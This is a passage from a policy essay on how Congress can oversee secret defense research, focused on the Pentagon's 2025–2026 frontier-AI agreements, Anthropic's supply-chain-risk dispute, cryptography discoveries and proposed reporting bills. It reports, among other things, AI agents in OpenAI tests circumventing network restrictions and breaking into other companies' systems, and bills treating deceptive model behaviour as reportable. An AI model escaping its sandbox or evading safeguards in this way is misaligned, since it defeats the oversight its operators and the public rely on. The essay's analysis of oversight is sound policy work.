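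Neither section has a waiver, so on paper Congress is entitled to hear more about secret research on craft of unknown origin than about a waived program for a new bomber.

When a company chooses to do UAP research itself, both sections also bar it from recovering the cost as overhead unless Congress gets the relevant information. Suppose the imaginary sensor firm spends $10 million studying an odd piece of metal and would normally recover $8 million through its government contracts. If it keeps the work from Congress, it must pay the whole $10 million itself.

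This puts a new kind of pressure on a contractor, because it applies even if no agency ordered the research or has a right to the results. But the firm can still keep its secret if it is willing to pay for the work itself. It could also describe the project as "advanced alloys" and claim the money as usual, and an auditor would have to know what the project really was to object. The Senate's version would have required the firm to report what it had, whether or not it wanted reimbursement.

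The negotiators' editing left phrases that refer to things not mentioned earlier in their sections. Section 1687 allows reimbursement if "such material and information" goes to Congress, but no earlier part of the section describes any material. The phrase makes sense in the Senate version, which first told contractors what to hand over. Section 7343 applies to contracts covered by "such instruction" but mentions no instruction before that. It presumably means the Pentagon's policy on independent research, which section 1687 cites by number. A company could cite these gaps if it contested either rule.

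The negotiators also listed activities that the spending ban could cover. Most involve recovering or copying UAP, but the last covers any aerospace craft whose propulsion does not use chemical propellants, solar power or electric ion thrust. Read literally, that would include human technology such as the nuclear rocket in the Timber Wind program.

### Why Congress could not settle the question

If every allegation is false, Congress should have been able to establish that quickly. According to AARO, the defense or intelligence committees already knew about the real programs that witnesses had misunderstood, so some members could have recognized that a supposed alien project was an ordinary secret one. But they could not say so publicly without revealing something about the real program, and other members had no way to check.

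The members pressing hardest for answers were not on the intelligence committees. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said they could not hear Grusch in a secure room before the hearing because of obstacles to getting him a temporary clearance. Representative Tim Burchett said that he, Luna and Matt Gaetz had been turned away at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida when they went there for information. At the public hearing, Grusch said under oath that he knew the companies and locations, but he could not identify them to the subcommittee. He repeatedly said that he had given the answers to the inspector general or the intelligence committees.

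Searching the companies would be harder still. No committee could inspect every cleared facility, and a company could keep an unclassified object outside them. A few inspections that found nothing would not persuade anyone who thought the material had been moved. Burchett said of Area 51, the secret Air Force site in Nevada, that the moving vans would have arrived as soon as Congress announced a visit.

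Congress therefore relied on the Pentagon to investigate a claim about the Pentagon and its contractors. AARO had access that the subcommittee lacked, but people who already distrusted the Pentagon had little reason to accept AARO's conclusion. A review board of outsiders with security clearances might have reached the same conclusion and been more widely believed.

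## What the Pentagon's AI agreements reveal

The companies that hold frontier AI are publicly known. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI built their models with private money and were selling them to the public before the Pentagon asked for military versions. Outsiders know far less about the companies' work with the Pentagon since then, because the government has released only part of the paperwork.

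On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to all four companies, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps with little human help, for combat, intelligence and office work, according to CDAO (2025). DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reported that officials would order and pay for work as they needed it, and that one official would not directly answer when asked whether they had ordered any.

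More came out in 2026, when journalists sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes these documents. The journalists could not have used the act to get the companies' own notes or test results.

### What the companies and the Pentagon give each other

All four agreements contain a clause on "information sharing". The Pentagon may give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also comment on its AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to explain how adversaries use AI.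 The briefings on adversaries can be classified.

Both sides have good reasons for this exchange. An officer who has never seen a model invent a source may trust it too much, and an engineer who has never read an intelligence report cannot tell whether a model summarizes one well. But the exchange also allows a subtle kind of contractor inheritance. Suppose a company learns from a secret briefing that its model misreads a certain type of radar report. Its staff can return the papers when the contract ends, but they will remember the problem. If they fix it by making the model better at reading technical reports in general, the company owns the improvement and can sell it to anyone, as long as it reveals nothing classified.

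The agreements cover both installing existing models on secret networks and some new research, since they call for the "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Congress needs to know who uses the installed models and for what. For new research, it also needs to know what the company found and who will keep the findings.

Later versions of the agreements added more work. The government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the released pages do not show whether the Pentagon bought wider use of a finished product or paid for something new. The Intercept also does not describe the data rights to the prototypes.

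The companies also agreed to forecast how their own next models might fail or surprise the military. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had focused on dramatic dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She also doubted that the companies were fit for the job, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' networks.

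Khlaaf is right about the conflict, but the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask the only people who have used an unreleased model. The danger is that officials may have nothing to compare the forecasts with. The companies building the A-12 also knew about its problems before anyone else and did not report them promptly.

The Pentagon has revealed little about its own checks. When DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted the four models before the awards, an official mentioned "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he used to discuss testing with reporters without giving away anything sensitive, and asked, "Why would we not?" The office may have done more testing than it disclosed.

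OpenAI amended its agreement on February 27, 2026, to put its models on classified networks. Under the amendment, the company places engineers with the military, including at combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field), to help staff install and use the system. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text, which could describe anything from a review board to an automatic log of requests.

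The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies' work gets less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its article.

### A model that rarely says no

Commercial AI models refuse some requests. ChatGPT, for instance, would not help a reporter rank targets for drone strikes. One of the released OpenAI documents, a contract update labeled P00003, listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables and defined them as national security models with "minimal refusal rates".

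OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. It told the reporters that the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when the company objected. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives several details that suggest otherwise. The journalists had requested only final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had also both signed a separate document on February 6 agreeing to an update with the same label.

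The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. A few hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since two versions of an update can carry the same label while the parties negotiate. The signed text would settle the matter, but neither side gave it to the reporters. (The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Either way, the Pentagon wanted the phrase, since even OpenAI says the department proposed it. If the lawyer's last answer is right, the Pentagon's records staff and its lawyer both mistook a draft for a signed contract, which gives Congress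 reason to doubt the files it would have to rely on.

It is also unclear how much difference the phrase would have made. Khlaaf thought it probably meant few or no safeguards, but the Pentagon may only have wanted a model that would not refuse ordinary military work, such as summarizing a report on explosives. The February 27 agreement has the same heading on testing and refining mission models. The text beneath it is blacked out in the public version, but a member of Congress with access to the passage could quickly read it.

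### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 agreement had two limits on how the Pentagon could use its model, Claude. The Pentagon could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Senator Warren (2026), in a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, set out how the agreement came apart:

- On January 9, 2026, Hegseth published a memo saying that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models.
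- On February 24, he reportedly gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits. Otherwise he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to compel it to provide its services.
- On February 27, after Anthropic refused, he announced the label. OpenAI signed its agreement the same day.
- On March 6, the Pentagon gave its commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's tools, and told contractors to stop using them for Pentagon work within the same period.

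Warren pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. She also cited press reports that the military used Claude to help choose targets in Iran after Hegseth announced the label.

The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a software company for permission, and voters never chose the company. Defense officials also said the uses Anthropic feared would be illegal anyway. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's approach, also worries about private firms making wartime decisions that belong to governments.

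The weak point in that argument is the word "lawful". US law lets agencies buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, including their phones' location histories, and an AI model could search millions of people's records at once. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, an account by the commentator thezvi that draws partly on private sources, reports that the Pentagon was willing to compromise on much of the wording in the last talks but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of such data. If that is right, the two sides disagreed about a real activity, and "any lawful use" would have allowed it.

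OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and then announced extra terms against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Brad Carson, a former congressman quoted in the same account, thought the extra terms were an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. He also explained how a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around them by arguing that searching data the government already owns is not "surveillance" as the law defines it.

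### What the new suppliers received

The Pentagon later signed agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (the parent of xAI) and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model. TechSpot reports that Claude had reached classified users largely through Maven, a military data platform supplied by the contractor Palantir. thezvi was confident that Anthropic's agreement also covered classified networks, but The Intercept reports that the follow-up deal Anthropic refused was meant to add them.

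When Total Information Awareness lost its sponsor, the company Hicks kept the work and found another agency to pay for it. Here, Anthropic left while the Pentagon stayed. The new suppliers could take over Claude's tasks and users, and the Pentagon could show them its own data and any records it had kept of Claude's successes and mistakes. Anthropic did not own Maven, so officials could in principle connect a different model to it.

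"We do not share our model weights," an Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025, referring to the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it. Shanahan said that having the weights would let the government do far more than having access to the model. Without the weights, the government could not give Claude to OpenAI to improve, as it might give a sensor's drawings to a rival contractor, so OpenAI had to start from its own model.

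Anthropic also kept the know-how around the model. According to thezvi, the company had made a special version, Claude Gov, that handled classified material better than the public one. Separate software monitored users' requests and could block them or flag them for later review. Anthropic's engineers helped run the system and could check that the safeguards worked, though it is unclear whether the contract gave them that right or officials allowed it. Any engineers who replaced them would have to learn for themselves which safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

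The loss could also hinder an investigation. Suppose a committee asks in 2028 why Claude recommended a particular target in Iran. Saved requests and answers would help, but to rerun those requests, an investigator would need the same version of the model with the same settings. If the Pentagon removed Claude without keeping a working copy, the only one left might belong to Anthropic, which by then would have fought the Pentagon in court.

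Open models would reduce this problem. Nvidia's agreement centers on models whose weights anyone can download, so the Pentagon can keep a copy, modify it and pass it to another contractor. An investigator could run the copy again but could not tell from it why the model made its decisions.

### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI.

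On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block work the contract allowed. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said that only its conduct mattered. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbidding contractors to use it on Pentagon work, but did not bar the company from the rest of the government.

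On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before completing the formal determination, although the law requires an agency to identify a threat and consider alternatives before it acts. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports their warning that no company could promise to keep its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to the same label.

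On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

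Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon through its contract, much as the legal scholar Ashley Deeks had hoped technology companies would, and lost the department as a customer. Other companies will have noticed, and they may be slower to object to a secret use of their models or to tell a congressional committee about it.

### Six senators write to the companies

On March 25, 2026, Senator Warner (2026) and five other Democratic senators wrote to the heads of several companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. They asked which models each company had provided to the Pentagon, on which networks and at what level of classification, and offered to receive the answers by classified courier. They also asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance.

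Mark Warner was well placed to know these basic facts because, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, he was one of the Gang of Eight. His questions suggest that the Pentagon had not told the senators much, though legislators sometimes ask about things they already know to get an answer they can use in public. Two days earlier Warren, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, had asked Hegseth for the full terms the Pentagon had offered OpenAI and Anthropic.

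The senators also asked whether engineers whom the companies place with the military could, if they held clearances, alert company leaders who did not. Suppose an engineer at a combatant command sees officers using the model in a way that the contract forbids. If the use is classified, the engineer is not allowed to describe it to a chief executive who lacks a clearance or a need to know. The company could then have a right to object but never learn of the violation. The engineer might lawfully pass on a vague warning, but would have to judge alone how much it gave away.

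When a reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Secrecy may not be the only reason for that answer, but a company cannot enforce its conditions for using its model if it cannot find out what the military does with it.

The senators also asked when each company would tell the proper congressional committees about unlawful or unethical use of its product, and whether any contract limited its freedom to do so. Existing whistleblower protections are of little help here because they cover individuals, not companies. An employee may have a right to speak to a committee even if the company has promised confidentiality and has no such right.

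The six senators belonged to the minority party and could not issue subpoenas on their own, so they depended on the companies' goodwill. Later, in August, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies answered, but Representative Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been as open as the members had asked. Casar led the request, so he is not a neutral judge of the replies. Still, the companies decided how much to reveal, even though the lapses happened at their own firms and not inside a military program.

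### The double black box

Deeks calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box". The inner box is the model. Its makers can see every number in it but cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. The outer box is the secret institution that uses the model. Independent researchers can study the public version of a model, but they cannot see what the military asks it or how officers act on the answers. A cleared congressional aide might see all of that and still be unable to tell why the model picked one building over another.

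In earlier secret research, someone could usually explain the puzzles. The engineers who built a stealth aircraft knew why it was hard to detect, even if they could not tell Congress. But a committee could question a frontier model's chief designer under oath, get honest answers and still not learn why the model made a mistake. The committee would have to rely more on tests, and ask who chose them and what they left out.

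A company can also change a frontier AI model's behavior in an afternoon, whereas most military equipment stays much the same for months after passing its tests. Around the time of the 2025 awards, xAI's model Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf attributed this to a change xAI's own team had made to the model's standing instructions. She saw it as a warning that AI companies, or even an adversary, could alter a system the military relied on. The appeals court's majority later accepted a similar fear about Claude, although Khlaaf wanted stricter independent testing and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

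Section 119's yearly report on special access programs is poorly suited to AI models, even if the Pentagon still sends it. A company may have replaced a model twice by the time a committee reads an official's January description of it. The committee would need to know which versions the military was using and whether anyone had repeated the tests after each change.

Ownership also differs. The government paid for most of the work on Fogbank and the A-12, so it had a strong claim to the results. The companies building frontier AI spent their own money first, and the government came later as one customer among many. The Pentagon may therefore pay for a military version and own very little of the underlying technology.

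Secret data complicates this further, because if a company adjusts a model using classified reports, traces of them can remain in the weights. Khlaaf warned that an outsider might recover this material from the model's answers alone. The adjusted weights would then need the same protection as the reports, even though the company had built nearly all of the model from public and private data. When the contract ended, the company would have no simple way to return the government's part and keep the rest.

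### The tests and the cryptography discoveries

The government has also been secretive about its own examination of frontier models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By December, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not establish why the administration kept it quiet.

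The reviews became partly public because of a discovery about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws had always been in the mathematics itself. The findings did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers or immediately threaten the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

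VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already been talking to the administration since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

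On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to newer cryptographic standards. It mentioned private disclosures by AI companies, but an official would not say which ones, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The same day, the NSA and two other offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, before the White House and the companies coordinated their statements on December 5.

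There were strong reasons to keep the methods secret. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it, and the owners of vulnerable systems needed time to replace them. VandeHei had described the reviews as a kind of hidden regulation but praised the government's handling of the discovery as smart and proactive. The reasons for secrecy are much weaker for a private briefing to the intelligence committees, which handle more dangerous secrets than this one.

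It is not clear what Congress was told. The companies' joint statement mentions only telling the US government. VandeHei and Caputo and colleagues describe conversations between the companies and the executive branch but do not mention a briefing for any committee. Officials may well have given one in private, but if they did not, it is hard to identify a rule they broke.

The reporting laws cover programs and agency activities, and the companies' research was at first neither. The companies made the discoveries with their own models, and no public account mentions a secret contract for the work. Under the executive order on classification, officials could not have classified the mathematics unless the government owned or controlled it. The months of silence seem to have depended largely on the companies' cooperation, although the NSA could classify its own analysis of the discoveries.

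The intelligence committees would have a better claim once the NSA became involved. The agency must keep them informed of its intelligence activities, and studying how to exploit or defend against a new weakness could well be one. The committees could also demand anything the companies had given the NSA. But if the companies had given it only a summary, they would still hold the full method, as Lawrence Farwell kept his algorithm.

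The request for a pause would be even harder for Congress to find. Asking private companies to stop a line of research may have been wise, but officials did not need to create a program or spend money to do it, so a committee looking through the budget would find nothing. The companies' other commitments would not necessarily reveal the request either. On December 3 the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced terms also call for a committee of each company's board to review compliance by the end of January, but they do not mention a report to Congress.

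## Ways to supervise AI work done in secret

From 1946 to 1977, one congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw nearly everything the government did with atomic energy, from power stations to the hydrogen bomb. It is the strongest precedent for supervising secret AI work because it came closer than any committee since to passing all three tests of accountability. Its members knew the work existed, had help understanding it, and could change it.

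### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either house could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Pentagon's atomic work, so the committee would still be informed about a project that moved there from the commission. Total Information Awareness, by contrast, lost most of its overseers when it changed agencies.

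The law also let the committee hire its own experts and technicians and borrow staff from the agencies. Its members had time to learn the subject. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, served from the committee's start until he left Congress at the end of 1974.

The committee also had unusual powers. It could subpoena witnesses and, as joint committees normally cannot, send bills to the floor of both houses. It eventually authorized the commission's whole budget, so officials who ignored its questions would still need its approval for the next year's funding.

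Critics said the committee came to promote what it was supposed to oversee. In 1949, most of the commissioners advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, campaigned for it. In the 1950s, leading members wanted the government to build power reactors faster than the commission did. By the early 1970s, people worried about reactor safety saw the committee as an ally of the industry. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished the committee in 1977.

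The hydrogen bomb is weak evidence for the charge, because McMahon knew what the commissioners thought and disagreed with them, which an informed overseer is entitled to do. Reactor safety is more serious. The committee neglected questions about it, and the monopoly that made the committee strong left other committees little authority to ask them, so nobody else in Congress could easily correct the neglect.

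A joint committee on AI would also have difficulty learning enough from government agencies alone, because AI companies own their models and often know more about them than their government customers do. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of almost all the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it, so the Atomic Energy Commission could tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy nearly everything there was to know. For AI, a duty to keep Congress informed would have to cover what the companies know.

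### What the Banks-Gillibrand bill would report

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, have proposed a bill that would put part of that duty on the companies. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would use the Pentagon's buying power to make AI suppliers more open before Congress passes any wider AI law.

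The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, including companies still bidding for them. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, under which a company would have to report:

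- with its bid, how it vets staff and protects its models, who can reach the model weights, and any past incidents, certifying at least every 90 days that this is still accurate and complete;
- within 72 hours of discovery, anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights;
- within seven days of finding that a problem is material, a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model.

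Only some of this would reach Congress. After a 72-hour notice, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the Armed Services Committees. If a company discovered on March 1 that someone had stolen its weights, the Pentagon would know by March 4 and the committees by March 11. The routine filings, and apparently the seven-day reports, would go to the Pentagon, so a committee might not hear that a model had evaded its safeguards unless someone judged this an acute risk. The Intelligence Committees would get no notice of their own.

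The bill mainly addresses spying. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal the technology and "exploit any weak link". A company could report perfectly on who can reach a model's weights without the committees knowing what the military was training the model to do. On the first test, the bill is a more reliable way for Congress to learn about trouble in secret work than about the work itself.

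It could still have made a difference to the cryptography discoveries of 2026. The 72-hour rule covers incidents and any "development" that presents an acute national security risk. If the Secretary's rules define that word broadly, a covered company that found its model could soon break common encryption would have to report it, and the Armed Services Committees would hear about it within days. But a company could argue that a weakness nobody can yet exploit is not an acute risk.

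Banks and Gillibrand introduced the bill on September 29, 2026, but it drew wider attention in October. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, and it is not law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless Congress passes it first or puts its provisions into another law. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a similar reporting rule as part of the annual defense bill.

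### Gillibrand's earlier bill

The reporting system grew out of a broader bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Armed Services Committees would hear about every reportable incident within seven days of the contractor's first report. Reportable incidents include deceptive behavior by a model, a large jump in its hacking ability, and its use to automate AI research, if the company has not already told the Pentagon. The bill covers any company that provides the Pentagon with a model the Secretary designates as frontier AI, regardless of the contract's value.

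The Pentagon would also have to notify the committees 15 days before it first used a new category of "high-consequence" AI, such as AI that helps choose targets for lethal strikes. The notice would summarize the testing, describe the safeguards and identify the people accountable for decisions. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could send the notice up to 48 hours after the first use. Before approving any such use, a senior official would have to confirm that the system kept records good enough for a later investigation.

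Congress would learn more from this than from the Banks-Gillibrand bill, but it has two gaps that matter for research. The 15-day notice applies to operational use, and the bill's definition leaves out training and testing in a controlled environment. A secret research project could therefore run for years before Congress heard of it, as long as nothing went wrong. The notice also covers a category of use, so the Pentagon might be able to replace one company's model with another's without sending a new notice.

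A smaller problem is a drafting error. The deadline for telling Congress runs from a report "under subsection (b)", but subsection (c) covers the contractor reports. The fix is easy, and Congress should make it, because an agency could use the error as an excuse to delay.

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, also from June, would partly address the replacement problem by requiring a new review of a weapon system when its AI changes significantly. It would also make the Pentagon keep records of how it selected targets, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. But the bill is about weapons, so a model that summarizes intercepted messages could change just as much without being covered.

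### AI in the defense acts

Separate bills often fail, so members try to attach their ideas to the defense act, which Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal 2026, signed on December 18, 2025, has AI provisions in several titles, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states, Legis1 reports. While the bill was in committee, members also proposed a security framework for the AI the Pentagon buys and a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes the security framework as covering staff, suppliers and tampering.

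These are sensible measures for keeping secrets, but they don't help Congress learn them. A section of the House's intelligence bill for the same year, listed by Bill Sponsor, was more relevant to contractors. It would have made the agencies' policies on using classified data to train AI models consistent. Otherwise, two agencies could give the same company conflicting instructions about a model trained on both agencies' secrets.

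For fiscal 2027, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas filed a much milder version of the Banks-Gillibrand idea. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls for voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors. The defense committees would receive a report by July 1, 2028, more than two years after he filed the amendment. A second House amendment, from Janelle Bynum of Oregon, would make a "functional bill of materials" for AI a condition of Pentagon contracts. This inventory of a system's parts would help a new contractor that had to take over the system.

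The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a review of how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting and a section on reporting novel uses of AI. If the reporting section became law and the agencies interpreted "novel" broadly, the committee could learn about work it did not know to ask about.

In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate the 2027 defense act. They disagreed about total spending and about how to respond to possible new military action against Iran, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. In such negotiations, lawmakers can drop minor AI provisions even when no one strongly opposes them.

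### People who could read the reports

If a committee learned that a model "exhibited deceptive behavior in 3 percent of evaluation runs", it would need someone with a clearance who could ask how the company chose the runs and what counted as deceptive.

Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its former body of scientific advisers, or expand GAO's technology team. The old office cost roughly $20 million a year when Congress closed it, about a tenth of the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements. For secret work, a small office with sufficient access would be more useful than a large one without it. Eight or ten engineers could serve all the defense and intelligence committees if the law gave them access to every program those committees oversee, rather than letting agencies decide case by case who needs to know. The engineers could also follow a project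 from one committee's jurisdiction to another's.

Senators have already asked questions that such staff, given standing access, could have put directly to the people running the tests. In October Banks asked the Pentagon for a staff-level briefing on insider threats at AI companies, including which offices were responsible for countering them and what resources those offices lacked, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. In August Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration how it judged whether a new model was a security risk, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

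Better staff would not be enough for Congress to act, as Diane Roark found with Trailblazer. The engineers would have the most influence if they also reported to the appropriators, because those members decide whether the next payment goes out.

GAO could help with larger reviews. A draft House bill would have it audit the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit could show that too many people had access to a model, but not whether the model worked well for its secret purpose. To learn that, Congress would have to ask GAO for a technical judgment and fund staff qualified to make it. Congress could also extend GAO's access to prototype agreements, which normally ends three years after the last payment.

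Inspectors general can inspect a program without being invited, but their reports can be as secret as the programs they review. A rule requiring every classified audit of an AI program to go to the committees within, say, 30 days would make their work more useful to Congress with very little extra effort.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like its own employees have, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the law require evaluators inside the laboratories.

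Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and another company's. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. An outside evaluator whose only job was to look for such activity might have pressed the issue earlier, but could also have misread the traffic.

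Secrecy would weaken outside testing of AI models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An evaluator without a clearance could test the public version of a model but not a version that a military customer had trained on secret reports. A few evaluators would need clearances, access to the specific program, and a legal duty to send their findings to a congressional committee. Without that duty, Congress would learn nothing from their work.

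Rosenbacke and colleagues note that today's evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They want a named person to answer for each important decision, and a written record of the decision before anyone acts on it. One of their rules would suit secret programs especially well: "Classification applies to the content, never to the existence of the record." A committee that knew a record existed could at least request it by date, which it cannot do with most contractors' notebooks.

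Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the NSA power to stop a powerful model's deployment. The agency would have 30 days to review a model before its first release or after a major change, and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This would replace some of the government's informal reviews with legal rules. But an intelligence agency would hold the power, and Congress would need a separate right to see what the agency recommended and whether the company complied.

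*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the government itself runs the country's most advanced AI development. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, and also whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a predefined list. The paper also proposes a board of technical experts, authorized by Congress to approve or reject new training runs. The reporting triggers would work equally well in a contract with a private company. But the reports would go to the board, the executive branch and internal auditors. Congress would create the board but could still know little about what it approved, so the law would have to require the board to report its decisions to a congressional committee.

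### When a committee asks the company

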